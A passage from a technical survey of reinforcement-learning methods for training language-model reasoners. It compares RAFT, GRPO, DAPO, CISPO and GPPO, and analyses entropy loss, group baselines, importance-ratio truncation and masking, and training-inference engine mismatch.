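| Method | Objective for each prompt | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, divided by all samples | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
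| Right answers only, averaged within each prompt | about log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, divided by the standard deviation | about 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

RAFT pools the correct answers from all prompts, which corresponds to the top row. All three objectives have the same optimum if the policy can learn to answer every prompt correctly. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of them to plain p.

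Hard prompts rarely contribute to RAFT. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and samples four responses, all four are wrong 81% of the time. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that such prompts need many samples to yield one usable response.

### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, mostly with four responses per prompt. Their RAFT++ adds importance ratios and PPO's clip to RAFT. Their Reinforce is a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, and Reinforce-Rej also discards uniform groups. The scores are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks.

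| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ scores 0.2 points below GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 below on Llama. Each method has only one score, so the gap on Qwen could easily be due to chance.

The training curves differ more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster with RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues infer that the policy stopped exploring and that training on wrong answers helps prevent this. The policy also moved away from its starting point faster under RAFT++, so part of the early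 lead may come from larger effective steps.

Raising the clip's upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model kept entropy more stable and improved RAFT++ late in training. The slowdown from discarding failures can therefore be reduced.

### Why entropy falls without failures

If the expected direction is right, something else must explain the loss of entropy. Suppose a policy has already learned a problem and writes one of two right answers, A or B, with equal probability. Every reward is 1, so in GRPO every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. RAFT reinforces whichever answer the policy sampled. One update might raise the probability of A to 0.6 or, equally likely, lower it to 0.4. The probability of A stays at 0.5 on average, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 bits in either case. Over many updates, the policy can drift by chance until it writes almost only one of the answers,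 and the reward doesn't correct this because both answers earn the same amount.

A baseline removes most of this noise when right answers are common. The table shows the mean squared size of one rollout's contribution to the update, divided by the mean squared size of the score function. These ratios are calculated on the assumption that the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward.

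| Rollouts used | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only, weight +1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Wrong only, weight −1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both, with a baseline of p | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The expected update is ∇p in every row. Dropping the failures adds hardly any noise when the policy solves a tenth of its problems, but makes the mean squared size of the update ten times as large when it solves nine tenths. This fits a method that does well early and stalls later. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same assumption in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* to prove that, in large groups, the group mean gives the smallest error of any baseline that depends only on the prompt.

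The middle row describes training on failures alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training on successes alone in two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. It measures Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

On the larger model, training on successes alone raised Pass@1, but Pass@k fell below that of the untrained model once k exceeded 8. Training on failures alone improved on the untrained model at nearly every k and scored highest of the methods compared at k = 256. It kept entropy close to the starting level, while training on successes alone reduced it quickly. PPO and GRPO were in between. On the smaller model, training on failures alone reached a Pass@1 of 94.0 on the MATH test set, against 93.9 for GRPO, while training on successes alone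 brought no improvement.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain the contrast token by token. Reinforcing a right answer lowers the probability of every token the policy didn't sample, including tokens that lead to other right answers. Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability to the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already were.

That describes a single sampled response accurately, but it can't describe the average. As they define the two losses, training on successes minimizes −p and training on failures minimizes 1 − p, which differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient. The difference in entropy must come from something the exact objective leaves out, such as sampling noise, clipping, several updates per batch or Adam's rescaling. Sampling noise plausibly contributes, because as accuracy rises, training on successes makes more updates while training on failures makes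 fewer.

Other experiments found the same entropy pattern but not always the same benefit. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on successes alone also shortened responses, while training on failures alone lengthened them. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on failures alone only matched DAPO on Pass@32. *EAPO* (2026) found the same changes in entropy and length in open-ended question answering. High entropy is useful only if the policy's alternatives include good ones. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on failures slowed the loss of entropy, but the steadier entropy came with lower accuracy on logic tasks.

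### Groups that are all right or all wrong

Plain GRPO already gets no policy gradient from a uniform group, so deleting one changes only the divisor and any KL or entropy term.

Reinforce has no baseline, so uniform groups do affect it. An all-wrong group makes all its responses less likely, even though it contains no correct response to reinforce. Xiong and colleagues removed uniform groups from Reinforce on the Llama model. Removing the all-wrong groups gave the largest increase in reward, while removing only the all-right groups helped little. Removing both kinds gave slightly higher reward and steadier entropy, and this version became Reinforce-Rej.

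The expected update helps explain the gain from removing all-wrong groups. With p = 0.05 and four responses per prompt, 81% of groups are all wrong. Right answers account for half of the expected update, and removing all-wrong groups doesn't change that half. The other half comes from wrong answers, and only the 14% of them that share a group with a right answer stay in the update. The method therefore discards 81% of the rollouts but only 43% of the expected update. The direction is still ∇p, though hard prompts carry less weight relative to easier ones.

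Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms Reinforce mainly because it drops uniform groups. But one of their runs subtracted the group mean from Reinforce's rewards, which also gives uniform groups zero advantage. Reward did not improve, and the policy moved further from its starting point. How the methods treat mixed groups must therefore matter too.

### Drawing replacements

Uniform groups take up space in a GRPO batch. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with only right answers kept growing during training, which left fewer useful groups. Its dynamic sampling replaces uniform groups with groups from new prompts until every group in the batch is mixed. If 60% of groups are uniform, a GRPO batch of 512 prompts has about 205 useful groups. Dynamic sampling would need about 1,280 prompts to collect 512 mixed groups.

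When the DAPO team added dynamic sampling as the last of its changes, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50, the largest single gain in the sequence. Training also reached the same score sooner. It needed fewer steps, and the extra sampling added little time to each one because the longest responses already took up most of the generation time. But each step used more sampled text, so the gain per step is partly due to extra data.

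Drawing new prompts doesn't change which objective the policy gradient follows. A prompt that produces mixed groups half the time appears in the filled batch half as often as one that always does, but its average update when it appears is twice as large for the same ∇p, so the two effects cancel. They wouldn't cancel if the code resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group. With eight rollouts, a prompt at p = 0.1 produces a mixed group 57% of the time, so resampling would give it 1.76 times its ordinary weight. At p = 0.01 the factor would be 13.

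Another option is to keep uniform groups and give them an artificial signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and proves an upper bound on how far the resulting update can differ from GRPO's.

### Are mixed groups biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups that do contribute. With G rollouts and rewards of 1 and 0, they show that the expected group mean, given that the group is mixed, is

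(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G).

The numerator is the ordinary mean p minus the contribution of all-right groups. The denominator is the probability of a mixed group. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this gives 0.1000 / 0.5695, or about 0.176. The baseline in a mixed group is then 0.076 too high on average, because the many groups with no right answer are excluded. Unless p is one half, leaving out uniform groups moves the expected mean from p toward one half.

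Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy prompts, so the policy learns too little from hard prompts. They also state that the baseline is unbiased if uniform groups are counted. The table shows the case of p = 0.1 and G = 8, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Advantage with a baseline of p | Average advantage in mixed groups | Share of these rollouts in mixed groups | Average advantage over all groups |
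|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.90 | +0.79 | almost 100% | +0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | 52% | −0.09 |

In both rows, the average over all groups is 7/8 of the advantage with the exact baseline, because of the own-sample shrinkage described earlier. That shrinkage is the only reason right answers to this hard prompt get too little credit. Wrong answers in mixed groups get too large a penalty, but the other 48% of wrong answers are in all-wrong groups and get no penalty.

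The whole expected update is therefore 7/8 of ∇p at any p. The conditional advantage is biased, but that bias doesn't carry over to the gradient. Zhou, Ye and colleagues derive the same result differently, by rewriting the leave-one-out update as an average over all pairs of rollouts. Each pair contributes half the difference in rewards times the difference in score functions, and its expected contribution is the true gradient. Pairs with equal rewards contribute zero but still count in the average.

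Yang and colleagues propose a correction that uses the policy's recent accuracy to judge how hard a prompt is. It gives more weight to right answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy ones. With GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. Reweighting prompts and answers this way can help for reasons other than correcting bias, so the improvement doesn't show that the original gradient was biased.

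Giving rare successes extra weight also reinforces lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the probability of a right answer into answers reached by reasoning and those reached some other way, such as guessing. Suppose the policy solves a problem by reasoning 2% of the time and otherwise guesses correctly 5% of the time. It is then right on 6.9% of attempts, and 71% of its right answers are guesses. RAFT trains on those guesses along with the reasoned solutions. GRPO also gives a lone success in a group the same large advantage whether the policy reasoned or guessed.

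### Dropping one side at a time

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops either the right or the wrong answers to each prompt. It replaces the group mean, as the baseline, with a quantile of the rewards, which is either 0 or 1 when rewards are 0 and 1. At the paper's standard setting, a prompt with at most 60% right answers gets a baseline of 0, so its wrong answers have zero advantage. A prompt with more than 60% gets a baseline of 1, so its right answers have zero advantage. About 80% of responses then contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

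Replacing the mean in DAPO with this baseline raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 39.7 to 48.2. Pass@16 hardly changed, rising from 71.2 to 71.6.

To separate the effects, Wu and colleagues tested each half of the rule alone, under two upper limits for the clip.

| Upper clip bound | Main problem in training | More effective half of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | entropy grows too much | dropping wrong answers on harder prompts |
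| 1.20 | entropy falls too far | dropping right answers on easier prompts |

With the looser clip, most of the entropy growth came from responses with negative advantages, and dropping wrong answers on harder prompts worked nearly as well as the full method. With the tighter clip, the order reversed. This agrees with the RAFT results. Dropping wrong answers tends to lower entropy, which helps when entropy is too high and hurts when it is already falling.

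Wu and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing. They argue that a higher baseline directly raises entropy, but their formula for the change in entropy after a small update omits a term. In a softmax over whole responses, the expected update changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its advantage and the average advantage. A constant baseline cancels in that difference, so it can't change the update's expected effect on entropy.

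In a large group, the quantile baseline gives the same expected update as the mean. Right answers alone with a baseline of 0 give ∇p, and so do wrong answers alone with a baseline of 1. The standard deviation is the same in each case. The benefits must therefore come from effects outside this calculation. Clipping is a likely source, since DAPO's recipe makes sixteen updates from each batch and which half of the rule worked better depended on the clip.

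The two versions also weight prompts differently. In the formulas for this test, a prompt that keeps both right and wrong answers has twice the expected update of a prompt that keeps only one kind. Dropping wrong answers on harder prompts therefore doubles the relative weight of easier prompts, and dropping right answers on easier prompts does the reverse. This change in weights, rather than entropy, may explain some of the difference between the two versions.

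## Tokens dropped because their probability has shifted

Some training code drops a token when its importance ratio w, the current probability divided by the probability at sampling time, is too far from 1. This test doesn't depend on what the text says or whether the reward is sound. The aim is to make the update less noisy or to stop the policy from moving too far on old data.

### Where importance ratios come from

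When a pipeline makes several updates from one batch, every update after the first uses responses from an older version of the policy. Asynchronous systems widen the gap because the copy of the policy that generates responses receives new weights only occasionally while training continues.

Ratios can differ from 1 even if the weights haven't changed. Most pipelines use one program, the inference engine, to write responses quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. The two engines add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the inference engine's most likely next token was "that", while the training engine's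 was a colon and a line break. In a smaller model the average difference was tiny, but the largest in a batch came close to 1 in log-probability, a ratio of about 2.7.

The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. A rounding difference can change which experts a token reaches (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The mismatch kept the reward from rising when the company MiniMax trained its own mixture-of-experts model (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two engines' probabilities from a little over 0.9 to about 0.99, and training then worked.

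### Exact weights, caps and masks

Importance sampling corrects for the shift by multiplying each token's gradient by its ratio. Let q be the token's probability at sampling time, p its current probability, and f its gradient term, which is the advantage times the score function. The average over sampled tokens is then

E[ w f ] = Σ q (p/q) f = Σ p f,

which is what fresh samples from the current policy would give at that point in the text. Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability 0.01 and now gives it probability 0.05, so its ratio is 5. The token turns up in one sample in a hundred and counts five times when it does, so on average it contributes 0.05f, as it should.

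Large weights make the gradient noisy. One measure is the effective sample size, 1/E[w²], which gives the fraction of the batch that is still useful after weighting. In the example, it is 86% if the other tokens lose probability in proportion. If the token's probability rises to 0.11 instead of 0.05, the effective sample size drops to just under 50%, even though the token turns up only once in a hundred samples.

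A cap c on the ratio limits the noise, and there are two ways to apply it. Truncated importance sampling keeps a token whose ratio exceeds the cap but gives it the weight c. Yu and colleagues credit this method to Edward Ionides, who published it in a statistics journal in 2008. Masking drops the token. The parts of the expected update that go missing are

truncation: E[ (w − c)⁺ f ]

masking: E[ w · 1(w > c) f ],

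where (w − c)⁺ is the amount by which w exceeds c, or 0 if it doesn't, and 1(w > c) is 1 for ratios above the cap and 0 for all others.

With a cap of 2, truncation gives the example token an average contribution of 0.01 × 2f = 0.02f, and masking gives it 0. The errors are 0.03f and 0.05f, respectively. Ignoring the ratio would give 0.01f, so for this token masking is less accurate than making no correction. The choice between truncation and masking matters most for ratios slightly above the cap. At a ratio of 2.1, truncation loses 5% of the token's contribution and masking loses all of it, while at a ratio of 100 truncation loses 98%.

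A masked token has an implied reward equal to the baseline, just like a discarded rollout. A truncated token has an implied reward of b + (c/w)(R − b), where c/w is 0.4 here. This is the earlier formula for a flagged rollout kept with probability p and not reweighted, with c/w in place of p.

Expected values leave out the noise that these methods are meant to reduce. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the example token's weight when the correct value is 0.05 and the weight is estimated from 10, 100 or 1,000 samples at the same point in the text.

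| Treatment | Average weight | Error, 10 samples | Error, 100 samples | Error, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.02 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Masked above 2 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| No correction | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

With ten samples, masking is narrowly the most accurate treatment, because the token probably won't appear, and if it does, weighting it by the exact ratio throws the estimate far off. With a hundred samples, truncation is the most accurate, and with a thousand, the exact ratio is. A long training run resembles the last column more than the size of one batch would suggest, because noise partly cancels across batches while a bias in a consistent direction accumulates.

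Capping also stops the baseline from cancelling. Suppose every possible next token has the same advantage A. The correct update is then zero, because the score function has mean zero. But masking the example token leaves an update of −0.05 × A times its score, and truncating it leaves −0.03 × A times its score. This update makes the token less likely if A is positive and more likely if A is negative, only because the token's probability had risen.

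Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this part of the update "drift" in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. It depends on the advantages only through their average. Subtracting a group mean doesn't remove it, because the advantages average zero only over the whole group. Their average is still positive in text on the way to a right answer and negative in text that follows a mistake. With no correction for the mismatch, the drift therefore pulls the trained policy towards the sampling policy in promising text and pushes it away after mistakes. Correcting with the exact ratio removes the drift, but truncating the ratio brings part of it back.

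### PPO's clip as a one-sided mask

PPO's clip, introduced earlier as a way to limit policy updates, also drops tokens from the gradient. With the usual bounds, it drops tokens with a positive advantage when their probability ratio is above 1.2 and tokens with a negative advantage when it is below 0.8. Tokens whose probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one their advantage favors keep their full weight, however extreme the ratio. Some implementations, including the training library verl, also drop tokens with a negative advantage once their ratio exceeds 3.

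This rule can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose the word "Wait" appears once in each of ten rollouts, six correct ones with an advantage of +1 and four incorrect ones with an advantage of −1, and its ratio has reached 1.5 in all of them. With exact weights, the total push is 1.5 × (6 − 4) = +3. PPO drops the six tokens from correct rollouts and keeps the four from incorrect ones, so the total is 1.5 × (−4) = −6. The update therefore makes the word less likely, even though it appeared in more correct rollouts than incorrect ones. The clip is working as intended here, since it keeps the policy close to the version that produced the data. Without such a limit, repeated updates could change a word's probability by a large amount based on only a few samples.

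Rare tokens reach the upper bound first. Suppose the bound is a ratio of 1.2, and an update raises a token's logit by 0.2 and leaves the other logits alone. If the token had a probability of 1%, its ratio is now 1.22, and the clip drops it if its advantage is positive. If it had a probability of 90%, its ratio is only 1.02. A token that starts above 83% can never pass the bound, because its probability can't exceed 1.

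### MiniMax-M1 and the reflective words

In early experiments, MiniMax applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model with its new architecture, and long chains of reasoning failed to develop. The team ran controlled comparisons and identified the clip as the main cause.

The affected tokens included "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The pretrained model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios tended to be high once training began. MiniMax made sixteen updates from each batch of rollouts, and the clip removed these words after the first update, so they could be missing from the other fifteen. Because reflective words happened to be rare, the clip in effect selected tokens by content, even though it compares only probabilities and advantages.

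*DAPO* had already raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 for a similar reason. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this was less effective with sixteen updates per batch. MiniMax instead developed CISPO (clipped IS-weight policy optimization), which gives each token the gradient

min(w, c) × A × ∇log π.

The code treats the weight min(w, c) as a fixed number, so a token at the cap still has a gradient. The method truncates weights and drops no tokens, despite the word "clipped" in its name. MiniMax set no lower bound on the weight and tuned only the cap. The paper acknowledges that the gradient is slightly biased. It also gives a general version with an optional mask that can restore PPO's rule for dropping tokens.

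To test CISPO, MiniMax trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than both GRPO and DAPO, and it matched DAPO's score in half the training steps. CISPO also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the treatment of ratios better than the comparison with GRPO does. However, this was a single comparison on one small benchmark, and the test model lacked the new architecture, on which the clipping problem had been especially pronounced.

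Keeping every token was not enough to make training stable. When MiniMax extended M1's responses from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of long responses became garbled. MiniMax attributes this to wrong answers growing longer faster than right ones, which caused large negative gradients to build up near the end of the text. Lowering CISPO's cap was one of several remedies.

MiniMax kept the method for its next models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training agents to write software and search the web over as many as 192,000 tokens, with importance weights clipped between 0 and an upper cap. The weights can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect and the rule is the same as in M1. Continued use shows that the method works at that scale, but the report doesn't compare it with PPO's clip on M2.

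### Klear-Reasoner's objection

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) saw the same loss of reflective words in preliminary experiments for *Klear-Reasoner*, and they describe a second drawback of PPO's clip. When the probability ratio of a token in a wrong answer has fallen below 0.8, the clip drops the token, so the rest of the batch can't lower its probability further. The policy may have to sample similar mistakes again before it unlearns them.

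Their alternative, gradient-preserving clipping policy optimization (GPPO), also keeps every token. If PPO would drop a token, GPPO weights it by the bound its ratio has crossed, and otherwise by the exact ratio. The table compares the methods' weights with bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, except that CISPO has only the upper bound, as at MiniMax.

| Advantage | Ratio | Exact weight | PPO | CISPO | GPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
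| Positive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Su and colleagues object that CISPO gives up PPO's pessimistic approach of restraining updates that look good while applying negative feedback in full. The third row supports this objection, since CISPO weakens the push against a token that has become more likely and appears in a wrong answer. They also object that CISPO gives too much weight to tokens with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen. That would apply to the version they analyse, which has a lower bound, but MiniMax used no lower bound in M1 or M2, so CISPO and GPPO agree in the second row.

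In the example with "Wait", where exact weights give +3 and PPO gives −6, CISPO gives 1.2 × (6 − 4) = +2.4 and GPPO gives 1.2 × 6 − 1.5 × 4 = +1.2. GPPO still counteracts large increases in the token's probability, but more weakly than PPO, and its total turns negative once the ratio passes 1.8. CISPO's total never changes sign in this example, because it always gives right and wrong answers the same weight.

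In the last row, GPPO's weight is larger than the exact weight, whereas truncation makes weights smaller. A token from a wrong answer gets a weight of 0.8 when its ratio has fallen to 0.5, and it still gets 0.8 when the ratio is 0.1, which is eight times the exact weight. This may speed up unlearning, as intended, but GPPO also keeps pushing hard against tokens that are already very unlikely.

Su and colleagues compared GPPO, CISPO and ordinary clipping (GRPO with DAPO's higher bound) from the same early checkpoint of their 8-billion-parameter model. GPPO did better than both other methods on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and was steadier than CISPO. CISPO beat ordinary clipping on AIME 2024. Training was stable with all three methods, and the gradient norm stayed mostly between 0.05 and 0.08, so keeping clipped tokens in the update did not cause instability, at least in this setting. The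 finished Klear-Reasoner scored 83.2% on AIME 2024 at a 32K limit, but the supervised model it started from had already scored 75.6%, and its reinforcement learning included other changes besides GPPO.

### Bias and variance when two engines disagree

A researcher can calculate the bias from capping or masking a token whose probability has shifted, because the token's reward isn't in dispute and the exact probability ratio gives its correct contribution to the gradient. Yu and colleagues did this for the mismatch between inference and training engines. To measure the bias from discarding a reward hack, a developer must first decide what reward the hack should have received.

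They start from an identity. Let p be the training engine's probability for the sampled token, and let d be the odds that the training engine gives the token divided by the odds that the inference engine gives it. The ratio is then

w = p + (1 − p) d.

The same disagreement in odds, d, produces a larger probability ratio, w, for an unlikely token than for a likely one. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of log d changed by less than a factor of two while the policy's uncertainty, 1 − p, varied over six orders of magnitude. A large d is therefore about equally abnormal for every token, whereas a large w mostly identifies tokens that were already unlikely.

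The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling, caps d instead of w. Capping d at 1 + λ limits the ratio w to 1 + λ(1 − p), so the cap on w tightens as the token becomes more probable. The table compares this cap, with the paper's λ = 2.3, to a fixed cap of 2 when the two engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of five.

| Training engine's probability | Exact ratio | Fixed cap of 2 | Calibrated cap |
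|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.80 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 90% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.23 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

In the running example, where a token's probability has gone from 0.01 to 0.05, the calibrated cap would give a contribution of 0.032f, compared with 0.02f under the fixed cap.

Across 6,000 positions in real responses, the fixed cap's bias was mostly on unlikely tokens. The calibrated cap had less than half as much bias on tokens with a probability below 0.3, but more on likely tokens. Its overall bias was 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for the fixed cap and zero for exact weights. It added 0.0081 to the variance relative to no correction, while exact weights added 0.0132.

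Exact weights can get much noisier as training proceeds. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues' upper bound on the error was more than twenty times as high with exact weighting as with no correction. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so limiting small ratios would have helped very little.

They then trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The masking method, IcePop, drops every token whose ratio is outside a fixed interval.

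| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation, fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masking outside an interval | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Truncation, calibrated cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Masking beat no correction on all three models and beat the fixed cap on two, even though it removes more of each extreme token's contribution. Its lead over no correction is several times the variation between seeds on the first model, but about equal to it on the other two. Masking may help because very large ratios often occur when the two engines send a token through different experts. The training engine's gradient then passes through experts that didn't produce the token, and even a capped version may be misleading.

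The number of tokens affected is a poor guide to the harm. Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, so that it truncated 4.3% of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8%. Average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9, compared with 28.9 for the untrained model. A variant of the calibrated method that also raised small weights scored 6.0. These changes to individual weights are modest, but they recur in every batch and don't average out. The calibrated method also needed a minimum width for the cap on very likely tokens. Without one, it truncated rounding errors and accuracy fell to 29.0.

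### Training runs without the mismatch

Even exact token ratios correct only the distribution of the next token given the text so far, not the probability of having reached that text. Correcting for the whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, which compounds small disagreements. Li, Zhou and Lan used a sampler that stored its weights in 8-bit precision and found a log-probability discrepancy of about 0.02 per token, which summed to 8.9 on long responses, a factor of about 7,300. In their runs, that discrepancy alone didn't bias the update beyond the ordinary gradient noise.

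A more complete check is to remove the mismatch and train again. The 2026 diagnosis mentioned above does this with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The first comparison made one update per batch, so it used no old data. With the ordinary engine vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on AIME 2024 from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same set-up reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Only the engine differed, so numerical disagreement alone can ruin a training run.

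With GRPO and several updates per batch, PPO's clip didn't prevent the problem. Its ratio needs the token's original probability, which can come from either the training engine or the inference engine. If the training engine recomputes it, the ratio starts at exactly 1 and the clip can't detect the mismatch between the engines. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero. With the inference engine's recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but didn't collapse at the end. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93.

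This reference run served as a baseline for judging corrections that discard data. One rule summed the mismatch over all tokens in a response and rejected the whole response if the total was too large. Rejection worked better when it was based on disagreement between the engines than on how far the current policy had moved since sampling. Whole-response rejection combined with truncated token weights tracked VeXact closely, and did so better than the other corrections.

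That is good evidence that discarding can stabilize training. The paper warns that rejection may also throw away useful samples, and that the rejection thresholds are largely guesswork without a mismatch-free run for comparison. The total tends to grow with response length, so a fixed threshold rejects long responses more often. Such a rule could therefore have some of the same side effects as discarding responses that reach a length limit.

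### A fixed bias and a growing one

Whether a small bias is worth accepting depends partly on whether it stays small. Li, Zhou and Lan split the logarithm of the ratio into two parts by running the training engine once more with the sampler's old weights:

log w = (log p_now − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from weight updates since the sampler last received the weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines when both use the old weights. In the reported runs, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant while the lag grew by two orders of magnitude.

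The experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic game Countdown for 40 steps, three times per method. One sampler used the current weights in 8-bit precision, and another kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows each trained policy's distance from one trained without mismatch, where 1 is the typical distance between two independent runs without mismatch. The runs without mismatch reached 46.5% accuracy.

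| Method | 8-bit sampler: distance | Accuracy | Stale sampler: distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, one update per batch | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Four updates per batch, no clip | 336 | 0% | 534 | 0% |
| Four updates per batch, PPO's clip | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0% |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Truncation at 2, drift removed | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

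The second and third rows give further evidence for masking. With the 8-bit sampler, PPO's clip reduced the distance from 336 to 14.3, about what one uncorrected update per batch gives. The clip therefore undid the harm from the extra updates but not from the engines' disagreement. It didn't help with the stale sampler, because its ratio measured movement only since the start of the current batch and excluded the much larger lag since the sampler's last update.

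Truncation was nearly harmless with the 8-bit sampler but much less adequate with the stale one. The discrepancy between engines biases each update by about the same amount, regardless of earlier updates. Bias caused by lag enters the next update, which can move the policy further from the sampler and increase both the lag and the bias. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncation kept training on course until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. By step 30 the distance had reached 152.

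A small bias is therefore worth accepting for lower variance when a few tokens cause most of the noise, the bias doesn't concentrate on tokens the policy needs to learn, and it doesn't grow during training. Truncation usually introduces less bias than masking at the same cap. Masking makes more sense when an extreme ratio suggests that the gradient is faulty, or when there are too few samples to estimate a rare token's contribution.

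When the lag keeps growing, fresh samples help more than a different cap. Li, Zhou and Lan's method removes the drift and drops tokens by PPO's rule, with the ratio measured against the sampler's weights. It also sends the current weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. This kept the distance below 2 for 40 steps on both models. Dropping tokens without updating the sampler did not prevent collapse on the larger model.
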